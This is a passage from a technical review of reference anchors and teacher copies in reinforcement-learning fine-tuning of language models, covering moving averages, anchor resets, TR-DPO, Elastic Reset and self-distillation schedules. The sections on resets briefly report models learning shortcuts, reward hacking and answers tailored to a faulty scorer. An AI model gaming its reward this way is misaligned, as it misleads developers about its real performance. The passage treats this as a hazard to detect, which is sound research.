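The WARP-style result is a reason not to treat the anchor as the main choice. That recipe also used a moving average as its anchor, but it scored less than a third as much as a moving average with a penalty on individual tokens. WARP itself worked well on Gemma with a penalty over whole responses, though it was used for conversation rather than search.

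The mathematics experiment does not separate the effect of the averaged anchor from that of the change in estimator. After training on 40,000 problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 50.8 per cent with GRPO and 53.9 per cent with EMA-PG on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The averages over six test sets were 50.3 and 52.8 per cent. Zhang and Ba attribute the gain to the averaged anchor, but their table compares only GRPO and the full EMA-PG method. EMA-PG also did better when the model had 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right. Zhang and Ba see this as evidence that averaging helps to preserve variety, but the change in estimator could also have contributed.

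Neither set of results includes the divergence from the initial model. A higher score could mean that the averaged anchor gives better results at the same divergence, or only that it lets the model diverge further. The WARP and J-BOND experiments measured this divergence, and in both, an averaged anchor let it grow past the point where a fixed anchor would have held it.

Zhang and Ba found that they needed some penalty to keep training from collapsing when they updated all the weights. An averaged anchor might have let Ivison and colleagues avoid choosing between milder collapses and a higher reward, by slowing the policy's changes without tying it to the initial model. However, neither team tested an averaged anchor on long command-line tasks.

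### EMAgnet: a test on games

Maidment and colleagues tried an averaged anchor on games with known exact solutions. They trained small networks by self-play on three two-player games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, a bidding game called Goofspiel, and a simplified poker. Each game had three variants: the standard game, one with an added forfeit move that was always worse than playing, and one where players had to cross a small grid to choose each move and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time. They measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best reply, which is zero for a perfect solution.

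The comparison methods used a fixed anchor that gave every action equal probability, and most of them weakened the penalty over time. The method with the averaged anchor kept the penalty constant. Over 24 runs per game, it achieved significantly lower exploitability in eight of the nine games, with no significant difference in standard rock-paper-scissors. In the grid version of Goofspiel, exploitability was 0.43 for the better of the two comparison methods, 0.28 for the policy trained with the average, and 0.11 for the average itself.

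The moving average has an advantage because it stops pulling the policy towards forfeiting soon after the policy learns to avoid it, while a uniform anchor keeps doing so. A fixed language model can have the same fault as the uniform anchor, for example when a pretrained anchor pulls a model back towards going off topic. But a well-trained initial model is a far better anchor than a uniform distribution. The experiment shows that a moving anchor can escape a bad starting point, but it does not test whether one preserves a good starting point, because these networks started from random weights and had no earlier abilities to lose.

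Averaging also suits games because two players who keep adapting to each other tend to circle the solution, so the average of their past policies lies near it. This advantage does not carry over to a fixed reward, where the policy mostly keeps moving in one direction and the average trails behind it.

The averaged copy played better than the latest policy in four of the nine games, with significantly lower exploitability. Similarly, Ramé and colleagues found that averages of the weights from their fixed-anchor Gemma runs did as well as or better than the latest weights at a given divergence. A developer who keeps an average for the penalty should therefore also test it as a candidate for the final model.

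### Choosing the averaging rate

The published rates give very different memories:

| Method | Share of new weights per move | When the average moves | Effective memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND | 2% | Every step | 50 steps |
| WARP | 1% | Every step | 100 steps |
| EMA-PG | 1% | Every ten steps | 1,000 steps |
| EMAgnet | 0.001% to 10%, tuned for each game | After each pass over the data | 10 to 100,000 passes |

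These numbers do not transfer directly between recipes, because the effect of a rate also depends on β, the learning rate and the length of the run. Maidment and colleagues tried 700 combinations of settings per game, with three runs each, which is practical for small networks but not for a large language model.

An average can follow the model too quickly. If η is zero, the anchor equals the latest weights and there is effectively no penalty. An average that follows very slowly stays close to the initial model throughout the run, so learning can stall as it does with a fixed anchor. Sessa and colleagues call these two dangers instability and limited optimisation. When they varied J-BOND's rate from 1 to 10 per cent on a smaller Gemma, the reward rose faster when the anchor moved faster.

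The lag equation shows where these failures begin. Take a direction in which the reward gradient is constant and αβλ is 0.001, and train for 5,000 updates:

| Effective memory (updates) | Distance moved, relative to no penalty | Initial weights' share of the average at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0% |
| 100 | 91% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 61% |
| Unlimited (fixed anchor) | 20% | 100% |

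With a memory of 10 or 100 updates, the penalty adds computation and barely limits drift in this direction, though it may still damp sudden jumps. The memory has to be at least comparable to 1/(αβλ), here 1,000 updates, to restrain the model noticeably. It also has to be much shorter than the run for the moving average to differ much from a fixed anchor.

A short trial of a slow average can therefore mislead, because the average still behaves much like a fixed anchor. After 5,000 updates, a model anchored to an average with a memory of 10,000 has moved only 29 per cent further than it would have with a fixed anchor. After 100,000 updates, it has moved ten times as far, because it keeps moving when a fixed anchor would have stopped it.

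The divergence from the average is also an unreliable measure of drift, since the two can move in opposite directions. Zhang and Ba show that a slower average settles at a larger divergence from the policy when β and the learning rate stay the same. With αβλ at 0.01, lengthening the average's memory from 100 to 1,000 updates makes that divergence about 3.3 times as large, but the model drifts from its initial weights far more slowly. Speeding up the average to reduce the divergence will therefore increase the drift.

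## Resetting the anchor to a recent checkpoint

A reset replaces the anchor all at once, unlike a moving average. Training then works as it does with any fixed anchor until the next reset.

### The procedure

The developer first decides when to reset the anchor, based on either the step count or signs that training has stalled. The training code then copies the policy's weights into the anchor, which brings the KL penalty to zero. Finally, the developer decides whether to clear the optimiser's state.

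Adam, the most common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Just after a reset, the average of gradients still includes the pull towards the old anchor, but this soon fades because the average covers only about ten updates at the usual setting. Clearing both averages removes the old pull immediately, but with no history to average, the first update moves every weight by the full learning rate. When gradients are mostly noise, a typical update is only about a quarter of that size. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first few updates avoids such a large first step.

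A reset also drops the measured divergence to zero, so a controller like Ziegler and colleagues' would lower β just when the reset has already let the model move further from the initial model. Holding β constant for a while after the reset prevents this. Saving the initial weights before the first reset lets the developer track cumulative drift.

### A fixed clock or a trigger

DeepSeek reset the anchor at fixed intervals when training R1-Zero, a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps with β at 0.001. Every 400 steps, the latest policy replaced the anchor, which makes 25 resets before the end of the run. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1 used the same interval. The company's longer account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that a policy can move far from its initial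 anchor over thousands of steps, and that the resets were meant to balance exploration against stability. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but without a matching run on a fixed anchor, we can't tell how much the resets contributed.

Resetting the anchor on a fixed schedule at least lets the developer calculate in advance how loose it could become. If every 400-step round had reached its optimum, the 26 rounds would have been equivalent to keeping the original anchor with a β of about 0.00004.

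NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, a blog post from August 2025, recommends resetting the anchor every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL jumps or validation scores stall. The reset keeps the optimiser's state. The post describes the new anchor as the current policy in one place and as the best checkpoint so far in another, and these can differ. If the best checkpoint is 100 steps old, the penalty does not fall to zero at the reset and starts pulling the policy back towards that checkpoint.

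DeepSeek and NVIDIA count steps differently, so their intervals are less similar than they appear. A DeepSeek step is a single update, and the team made 16 updates from each large batch of responses, so 400 steps covered only 25 rounds of generation. If NVIDIA kept the four updates per step of its earlier recipe, its 200 to 500 steps would be 800 to 2,000 updates over 200 to 500 rounds.

Resetting only when a trigger fires keeps the old anchor in place while training goes well, but the trigger needs a reliable signal. If a model is right half the time, its score on 200 validation questions with one attempt each has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a two-point drop doesn't justify a reset. A jump in KL is also ambiguous, and resetting returns the measured KL to zero even if the cause of the jump remains.

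### NVIDIA's prolonged training run

The main evidence for triggered resets comes from *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA's study of July 2025. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. When they extended the first run with the same settings, its validation score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. At other times the scores levelled off while the KL from the anchor jumped. The team responded with a "hard reset", which copies a recent policy into the anchor and clears the optimiser's state.

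Seven more runs followed, each continuing from earlier ones:

| Run | What the team changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point: four kinds of task, responses limited to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset only | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
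| 4 and 5 | Penalised responses that did not end properly | Responses became a little shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, and 32 responses per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and response lengths rose again |
| 8 | Doubled the length limit and returned to 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end, the model had gained 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming, 25.1 on science, 18.1 on instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from correct formatting, since the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets. The validation set that guided the resets included parts of the final benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores somewhat.

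The reset is the only change between Run 1 and Run 2, which is not true of any other step, but the team reset the anchor and the optimiser together. If Run 2 began from a snapshot taken before the Codeforces drop, some of the recovery also came from discarding the bad updates. The study includes separate tests of several other parts of the method, including the sampling temperature and the clipping range, but no run that resets the anchor alone or lowers β instead.

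At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats subtracts only 0.01 reward points, so it is not obvious how the penalty could have constrained the model. The study nevertheless reports that the KL term came to dominate the loss. This may be because the team used the k3 estimator, which grows exponentially with the log-ratio when the policy makes a token much rarer than it was under the anchor. A token that is 10,000 times rarer adds about 9,990 nats, or one whole reward point at that β. A few such tokens could produce both a jump in the measured KL and a large, harmful update, and a reset would remove both by making the two models identical again. The later recipe from NVIDIA uses k2 and limits each token's log-ratio to 10, so no token can add more than 50 nats. A developer who sees a jump in KL should therefore check whether a handful of tokens caused it before attributing it to the anchor's age.

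### Long runs without resets

This model can also be trained for thousands of steps without resets. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same initial model for 4,380 steps with no KL penalty, no resets and fixed settings. Accuracy rose steadily, without the collapses or plateaus that had led NVIDIA to intervene. The final model averaged 54.87 per cent on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.08 for ProRL v2, and they estimate that it needed half as many training tokens.

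The comparison shows that a long run can stay stable without any anchor. However, it gives JustRL an advantage, because JustRL trained only on mathematics while NVIDIA divided its training among five subjects. It also doesn't show which model kept more of its other abilities.

Resets do not end every plateau either. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports small gains when the company trained its 3,000-step ProRL v2 model for another 535 steps. The mathematics score rose from 61.69 to 62.02, and the logic puzzle score rose from 61.29 to 62.10 before falling to 61.45. The engineers made further progress by sampling 512 responses per prompt instead of 16. After 98 hours, this approach scored higher on mathematics, programming and puzzles than the old recipe did after 134 hours. After 394 hours, it reached 63.66 on mathematics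 and 63.40 on puzzles.

Sampling was a plausible bottleneck. If a model finds a useful solution once in 500 attempts, a group of 16 responses has a 3 per cent chance of containing one, and a group of 512 has a 64 per cent chance. Moving the anchor does not directly change these odds.

### Resets when training on fixed preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and generates no text during training. It uses a fixed set of response pairs in which people or a model have preferred one response, y_w, to the other, y_l. For each pair, the loss is

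−log σ(β · m),  with m = log( π(y_w)/π(y_l) ) − log( π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ),

where π_ref is the anchor and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The margin m measures how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred response since it was identical to the anchor.

The pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−βm), where m is the margin. This weight is 0.5 at the start, when m is zero. With β at 0.05 and a margin of 60 nats, it is only 0.047, less than a tenth of its original value. The curvature of the loss, which determines how much the gradient changes with the margin, also shrinks. Its main term is proportional to σ(βm) · σ(−βm), which falls from 0.25 to 0.045. Copying the policy into the anchor resets every margin to zero and restores both values.

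Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspected that the lost curvature causes harm. DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely, so probability moves to text that isn't in the data. They argued that a flat loss makes this shift hard to reverse once it has begun. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair, ordinary DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the pair, while resets reduced the probability of those sequences. But the shrinking weight is also useful because it stops training from pushing indefinitely on a preference the model has already learned, and each reset removes that limit.

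TR-DPO updates the anchor in one of two ways. The hard rule copies the policy's weights into the anchor every τ steps. The soft rule makes the anchor a moving average of the policy's weights, where α is the share of new weights at each step.

They compared hard resets at different intervals on two models. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogues, they used GPT-4 to compare its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on general instructions on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also uses GPT-4 as judge and corrects for response length. The numbers of resets below are calculated from the dataset sizes and a batch size of 128.

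| Steps between resets | Resets, Pythia | Wins and losses against DPO, Pythia | Resets, Llama 3 | AlpacaEval 2 score, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets (DPO) | 0 | – | 0 | 18.2% |
| 16 | – | – | 29 | 26.4% |
| 32 | – | – | 14 | 27.7% |
| 64 | 19 | 29.6% and 51.0% | 7 | 24.3% |
| 128 | 9 | 39.8% and 40.0% | 3 | 21.7% |
| 256 | 4 | 41.0% and 35.0% | 1 | 20.3% |
| 512 | 2 | 41.8% and 34.2% | – | – |
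| 1,024 | 1 | 42.8% and 34.6% | – | – |

The best interval for Llama 3 was 32 steps, yet resets every 64 steps made Pythia clearly worse than ordinary DPO. Training was unstable at intervals below 16 steps. The small differences in the Pythia column mean little, because with 500 comparisons a gap of less than about 8 points between wins and losses could be due to chance. Elsewhere the paper reports both 39.8 and 36.8 per cent for the same 512-step setting. The Llama 3 gains are much larger than their error margins, although the Llama 3 DPO score comes from another team's earlier paper.

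Other losses can be even more sensitive to the reset interval. With KTO, which scores responses individually instead of in pairs, resetting every 512 steps beat the ordinary version by 40.4 to 33.6 per cent on the dialogue task, but resetting every 1,024 steps lost by 79.0 to 11.8 per cent.

The soft rule worked best at α = 0.5 to 0.6 on Pythia and 0.8 on Llama 3, where it scored 27.3 per cent. At α = 0.6, the anchor trails a steadily moving policy by only two-thirds of one update, so it should behave like a very frequent hard reset, which was unstable. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. The summarisation results are also puzzling. The listed settings give a run of about 573 steps, so a 512-step interval allows only one reset, about 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. It is hard to see how such a late change could produce the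 large gains reported, such as 52.5 per cent wins to 38.2 per cent losses for one 6.9-billion-parameter model.

The more useful comparison is of quality at equal divergence from the initial model. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia with different values of β and had GPT-4 rate the responses for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. At low divergence, the fixed and moving anchors did equally well. As divergence increased, quality began to fall sooner with the fixed anchor, and the moving anchor reached a higher peak. Lowering β with the fixed anchor did not reach that peak. The ratings covered only 150 provocative prompts, so they do not show whether the pattern holds for ordinary requests.

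Training took between 3 and 7 per cent longer. A moving anchor also rules out the common DPO practice of computing the anchor's probabilities for the whole dataset once and then removing the anchor from memory.

### Moving the model back instead

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) introduces Elastic Reset, which resets the policy instead of the anchor. The method keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At each reset, it replaces the policy with that average, then replaces the average with the initial model. Any KL penalty still uses the initial model as its anchor. Elastic Reset undoes some of the policy's movement away from the initial model, whereas an anchor reset lets the policy move further.

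How much drift a reset undoes depends on how much of the initial model remains in the average. If the average keeps 99.5 per cent of its old weights at each update, the initial model still makes up 27 per cent of it after 260 updates, but practically none after 20,000. With 20,000 updates between resets, the policy would return only to a smoothed version of its last few hundred updates. Any reduction in drift would then come mainly from averaging out noise.

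The clearest results come from a translation task. The researchers trained one model to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German, but scored only the German. The first model could therefore drift into poor English as long as the second still understood it. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better:

| Method | German (task) | English (retention) |
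|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| No protection | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Extra training on the original translation data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset lost 0.3 points on the task and kept the English as good as the frozen model's. After the first reset, the task score dropped slightly and recovered within 5,000 of the run's 50,000 updates, while the English stayed better than before the reset.

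The gains were smaller when GPT-2 was trained to write positive film reviews. Elastic Reset reached an average sentiment of 0.611 and a perplexity on real reviews of 33.32 (lower is better), compared with 0.596 and 33.45 for PPO with a KL penalty. Both differences are within the reported errors. In ablations, resetting only to the average worked better at low reward, resetting to the initial model worked better at high reward, and the full method, which uses both resets, combined the two advantages.

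In their largest test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions. Reward rose by 0.96 with Elastic Reset and 0.81 with PPO. On HumanEval, a programming test outside the training task, the initial model solved 11.0 per cent of problems at the first attempt. PPO reduced that to 7.8 per cent, and Elastic Reset left it at 11.0. The reward models used for scoring were trained on the same kind of data as the reward model used to train LLaMA, so they could share its faults. The researchers warn that the method is sensitive to when resets happen, which they chose by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

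### When a reset protects a fault

Stalled scores and a jump in KL are common reasons to reset an anchor, but they can also mean that the model has learned something harmful. If it has, the penalty will preserve it after the reset.

Suppose a developer resets the anchor after a shortcut has risen from 1 to 60 per cent of responses, then discovers the shortcut and changes the scorer so that using it lowers the score by one point. With β = 1, training would reduce the shortcut to 0.4 per cent of responses under the original anchor, but only to 36 per cent under the new one, which pulls the model back towards 60 per cent.

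NVIDIA's third run could have had this problem. The model had begun to repeat its answers and run on without stopping, and an anchor copied from it would not have discouraged repetition. The team responded by penalising responses that did not end properly. When resets follow a fixed schedule, nobody has to check for such problems first. In R1's second reinforcement learning stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, Guo and colleagues used rewards based on human preferences only for the last 400 because they had seen longer training lead to reward hacking. The stage kept most of the earlier settings. If these included the 400-step reset interval, the anchor was reset at step 1,600, during the period when the reward was easiest to exploit.

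Before a reset, the developer should test the candidate anchor as thoroughly as a model about to be released. It needs to compare well with both the initial model and the previous anchor on tasks outside the training set, using a scorer that was not used in training. Reading a few dozen responses can reveal faults that the scores miss, such as repetition, mixed languages or answers tailored to the scorer. A sudden change in response length is another warning sign, and it is easy to measure. Some methods that use a model's own earlier weights as its teacher update the teacher only if the new weights pass this kind of test.

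To check whether the anchor is the problem, the developer can start short runs from the same snapshot that reset only the anchor, clear only the optimiser, or only lower β. If clearing the optimiser alone restores progress, the old anchor can stay. If the candidate fails its tests, it is safer to return both the policy and the anchor to the last snapshot that passed, and to repair the reward or the data before continuing. Replacing only the anchor with that snapshot would leave the faulty policy in place and rely on the penalty to pull it back, which is unlikely to work with a β as small as 0.0001.

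## Choosing a teacher when a model learns from its own earlier weights

In the methods described so far, a reward or a set of preferences determines what the model should learn, and the copy only limits how far or how fast the model changes. With a self-teacher, the copy's predictions are the learning target. This difference matters most when the copy is poor, because an outdated anchor slows learning, while a teacher that has learned an undesirable behaviour reinforces it in the model at every update.

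### Target networks in deep Q-learning

Reinforcement learning faced a similar problem well before language models did. Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. When an action earns a reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the target for the estimate is

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

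where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. Part of the target is therefore the network's own estimate. The same weights produce both, so an update that raises Q(s, a) often raises its target too.

This can go wrong. For example, suppose that no reward is available, so every value should be zero, but the network gives one situation a value of w and the next a value of 2w. With γ = 0.99, the target for w is 1.98w. If each update closes a tenth of the gap, it multiplies w by 1.098, and the error grows more than a hundredfold in 50 updates.

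In 2015 work on Atari games, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed the targets with a separate copy, called the target network, and replaced its weights with the current ones only at fixed intervals. Other methods update the copy as a moving average of the current weights. In the example, copying the weights every 1,000 updates makes the error roughly double over that interval, instead of growing by a factor of about 10⁴⁰. With a moving average that shifts 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current weights at each update, the error grows 2.6-fold. Both methods slow the feedback enough here for any real rewards to correct the estimates, though neither removes it.

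### Averaged teachers in semi-supervised learning

In semi-supervised learning, only a few of the training examples have labels. Mean Teacher (Tarvainen and Valpola, 2017) trains a network on those labels and also trains it to match the predictions of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the first network's weights. This matching also uses the unlabelled examples. The averaged network gives steadier targets than the latest network would, and training on the labels keeps correcting errors that the two networks share.

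In their review of self-distillation, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) trace the averaged teachers of language models back to this method. They also note that researchers who train models on unlabelled images disagree about whether averaging is necessary. BYOL relies on a slow average, while SimSiam works without one, provided that no gradient passes through the copy that supplies the target. When the gradient was allowed through, SimSiam's accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent.

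### How a language model can teach itself

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, one round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to the problem alone.
2. The training code gives the teacher the problem, the solution and the policy's response. The teacher writes nothing. It only computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in that response.
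3. The code compares these probabilities with the policy's own and updates the policy to reduce the difference. The teacher receives no gradient.

If the policy gives the token "minus" a probability of 0.6 at some position and the teacher gives it 0.9, the update raises that token's score in proportion to the 0.3 gap. Every token gets its own correction, whereas GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole response.

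The extra information can also be an expert's demonstration, an error message or a successful response to the same prompt, but it helps only if the model can use it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version called SDFT, in which the teacher sees a demonstration. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 42 per cent of the paper's tool-use problems unaided and all of them with a suitable demonstration in the prompt. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven with 14 billion.

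A self-teacher also acts as an anchor. Let c be the extra information, x the prompt and y the response. The gap between teacher and policy then splits into two parts:

log( teacher(y|x,c) / policy(y|x) ) = log( teacher(y|x,c) / teacher(y|x) ) + log( teacher(y|x) / policy(y|x) ).

The first term on the right is the change the information makes to the teacher's prediction, and it acts as a reward. The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from the teacher's weights, with β = 1. Shenfeld and colleagues derive a similar reward for when the teacher and policy have the same weights, which makes the penalty zero.

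With a frozen teacher, the policy can at best learn to behave without the information as the initial model behaves with it. A refresh, which copies the policy's current weights into the teacher, removes that limit because the information can then shift the predictions again from their new starting point. If it shifts the log-odds of some token by d each time, k rounds shift them by k·d, just as repeated anchor resets do.

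### Two opposite findings about a frozen teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers. The frozen initial model gave stable training but consistently weaker results, because it did not reflect what the policy had learned. Using the policy's current weights made training severely unstable, which they attribute to small random changes in token probabilities that the loop between policy and teacher can quickly amplify. A moving average of the policy's weights was stable and gave the best final performance.

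Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found the reverse on mathematics. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, with SDPO, a self-distillation method that normally uses an averaged teacher. When the teacher was an average that took in 5 per cent of the policy's weights at each step, responses shortened more and accuracy fell further than with a frozen teacher.

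In their experiments, however, even the frozen teacher made the policy worse. When the teacher saw full solutions, including the reasoning, the policy's score fell by about 40 per cent on AIME 2024 and by about 15 per cent on AMC 2023, an easier competition. GRPO slightly improved both scores. For this model, the comparison therefore shows which teacher does less damage, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues compared teachers in a setting where self-distillation worked.

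### A feedback loop of growing confidence

Kim and colleagues suggest that the averaged teacher did more harm because of a feedback loop. Because the teacher is given the solution, it assigns low probabilities to words that express doubt, such as "wait" and "maybe". The policy learns to leave these words out, even though it isn't given the solution and may need to revise its reasoning. If the policy's weights are then averaged into the teacher, the teacher starts out more confident and pushes the policy further in the same direction.

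With the full solution in its prompt, the model writes much shorter responses and expresses uncertainty less often. On 100 problems, it averaged 13,054 tokens per response without the solution and 1,873 with it. Markers of uncertainty, counted using a list of ten words, fell from an average of 182.5 to 8.8 per response, or from 14 to about 5 per 1,000 tokens.

Learning to write this way hurts accuracy. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses that it had written while it could see the solution, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. When they instead used 800 correct responses that it had written without the solution, it scored 51.0 per cent. Separately, they penalised the ten words during GRPO. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation, so losing these words seems to cause part of the decline.

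The loop is an interpretation, because the team compared teachers with and without updates but did not measure whether each new version of the teacher was more confident than the last. A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose the model writes "wait" at 10 per cent of the points where it might reconsider, and giving the teacher the solution divides the odds of that word by 2.7. With a frozen teacher, the model's rate settles at 4.0 per cent. If the teacher takes the model's new weights each time the model matches the teacher, the rate falls to 0.08 per cent after five rounds.

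The same arithmetic applies to useful changes. If the model takes a correct step 10 per cent of the time, and the solution multiplies the odds of that step by 2.7, a frozen teacher raises the rate to 23 per cent, while five rounds with a teacher updated each round raise it to 94 per cent. This could explain why Shenfeld and colleagues found the frozen teacher too weak. In practice, each round probably has a smaller effect than the last, because a solution should add less once the policy has learned what the solution contains.

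Shenfeld and colleagues saw a mild case of the policy copying an unwanted habit from its teacher. Their models sometimes began a response with "Based on the text…" when they had been given no text, because the teacher had been given one. Leaving the first few tokens out of the training loss largely stopped this.

### Why a good schedule collapsed after 100 steps

Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, varied only the teacher's update schedule. They trained Qwen3-8B on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on another 210, sampling 16 answers to each. The teacher saw a successful response from the same group of samples when there was one, and otherwise any available feedback. The table gives accuracy at the end of separate runs of 100 and 300 steps:

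| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every step | Stopped at step 16 | – |
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 0.225 | – |
| Refreshed every 3, 4 or 5 steps | 0.673, 0.656, 0.653 | – |
| Refreshed every 8, 10 or 20 steps | 0.596, 0.669, 0.629 | – |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 0.755 | 0.000 |
| Average, 10% new weights per step | 0.645 | – |
| Average, 4% new weights per step | 0.713 | 0.713 |
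| Frozen initial model | 0.697 | 0.725 |
| Frozen from step 100 | – | 0.765 |
| Refreshed only after passing three checks | – | 0.806 |

Refreshing at every step or every other step clearly failed, with responses growing far too long. Small differences among the other 100-step results deserve little weight, because the paper reports no repeat runs for this comparison and the scores for intervals from 3 to 20 steps go up and down with no clear pattern. The 50-step schedule beat the average by 4.2 points, which is less than the 7.7-point spread among those intervals. A 100-step run on the 50-step schedule also depends on only one refresh, at step 50, since a refresh at step 100 comes too late to affect it.

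In the 300-step run, the 50-step schedule reached 0.744 at step 187 and fell to zero two steps later. Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the refresh at step 150, when the policy's output was unusually random. The refresh copied that unstable state into the teacher, and training then reinforced it until the model produced only repetitive text. Later refreshes copied the damaged model, so there was no stable teacher left to correct it. The run with a teacher frozen from step 100 supports this account. It skipped the refresh at step 150 and all later ones, and it did not collapse.

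The 50-step schedule collapsed to zero in all three runs with different random seeds, between steps 189 and 230. It also collapsed to zero in all three runs on a biology task. The averaged teacher never collapsed, but its chemistry run peaked at 0.798 and ended at 0.713, and the policy's output grew steadily more random. Both frozen-teacher results at 300 steps come from single runs, so the frozen initial model's 1.2-point lead over the averaged teacher at that point is no more reliable than its deficit at 100 steps.

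### Refreshing only when the policy has improved

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to refresh the teacher only when the policy passes three checks, which they call gates. The training code looks every five steps and copies the weights only if:

- at least 30 steps have passed since the last refresh;
- the average training reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above its level at the last refresh;
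- the longest response in those five steps is no more than 3.2 times the average length.

The waiting period keeps the teacher from copying every fluctuation in the policy. The reward gate blocks a copy when the policy has stopped improving or got worse. The length gate checks for a few very long responses. In the run that refreshed the teacher every two steps, these had become more common about 12 steps before the average length jumped.

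On the chemistry task, the teacher was refreshed at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the third refresh was 0.844, so a fourth required a reward above 0.894, which the policy never reached. The teacher stayed frozen for the last 170 steps, while test accuracy rose from 0.752 to 0.806. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1 and each refresh requires a gain of more than 0.05, so a run of any length has fewer than 20 refreshes. A gated teacher therefore eventually stops changing, which a fixed refresh schedule or a moving average does not guarantee.

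Removing one gate at a time, in single runs, shows which matter most:

| Gates in use | Refreshes | Final accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| No waiting period | 12 | 0.731 | 0.768 |
| No reward gate | 6 | 0.000 | 0.781 |
| No length gate | 4 | 0.771 | 0.792 |

The run with only the other two gates collapsed at step 218. However, the reward gate uses the training reward, so a policy that has learned to exploit a faulty scorer will also pass it. Exact-match answers make such exploitation difficult here, but a learned reward model would require the same independent tests as an anchor reset.

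Over three seeds, the gated teacher averaged 0.805 accuracy on chemistry and the moving average 0.711. Much of that gap comes from the moving average's late decline. Comparing each run's best accuracy instead gives 0.809 and 0.795, so a developer who saves snapshots and keeps the best one would gain less from the gates. On biology, the final scores were 0.482 and 0.471, a difference of about half a question on a 50-question test. In single runs on physics and tool use, the gated teacher scored 4.3 and 5.5 points higher than the moving average. The team chose the thresholds from the 100-step chemistry runs and did not retune them for the other tasks.

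### Moving the teacher in blocks

Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends on keeping the teacher completely fixed between refreshes, and not on how old its weights are. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a similar idea on mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. They trained with SDPO for 50 steps and averaged the scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge:

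| Teacher | Average over five benchmarks | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.4% | 32.7% |
| Frozen initial model | 71.9% | 56.4% |
| Full refresh every 10 steps | 72.9% | 57.5% |
| Moved 40% of the way every 10 steps | 71.8% | 55.0% |
| Average, 5% new weights per step | 65.3% | 34.4% |

Moving 5 per cent of the way at each of ten steps covers about 40 per cent of the distance, so the last two teachers move by about the same amount overall. Making the move all at once and then holding the teacher fixed added 6.5 points. The full refresh moved the teacher even further and did better still, so moving too far cannot by itself explain the average's poor result. The full refresh's one-point lead over the frozen teacher is less certain, because the table gives no repeat runs and the lead amounts to less than one of the 60 AIME problems.

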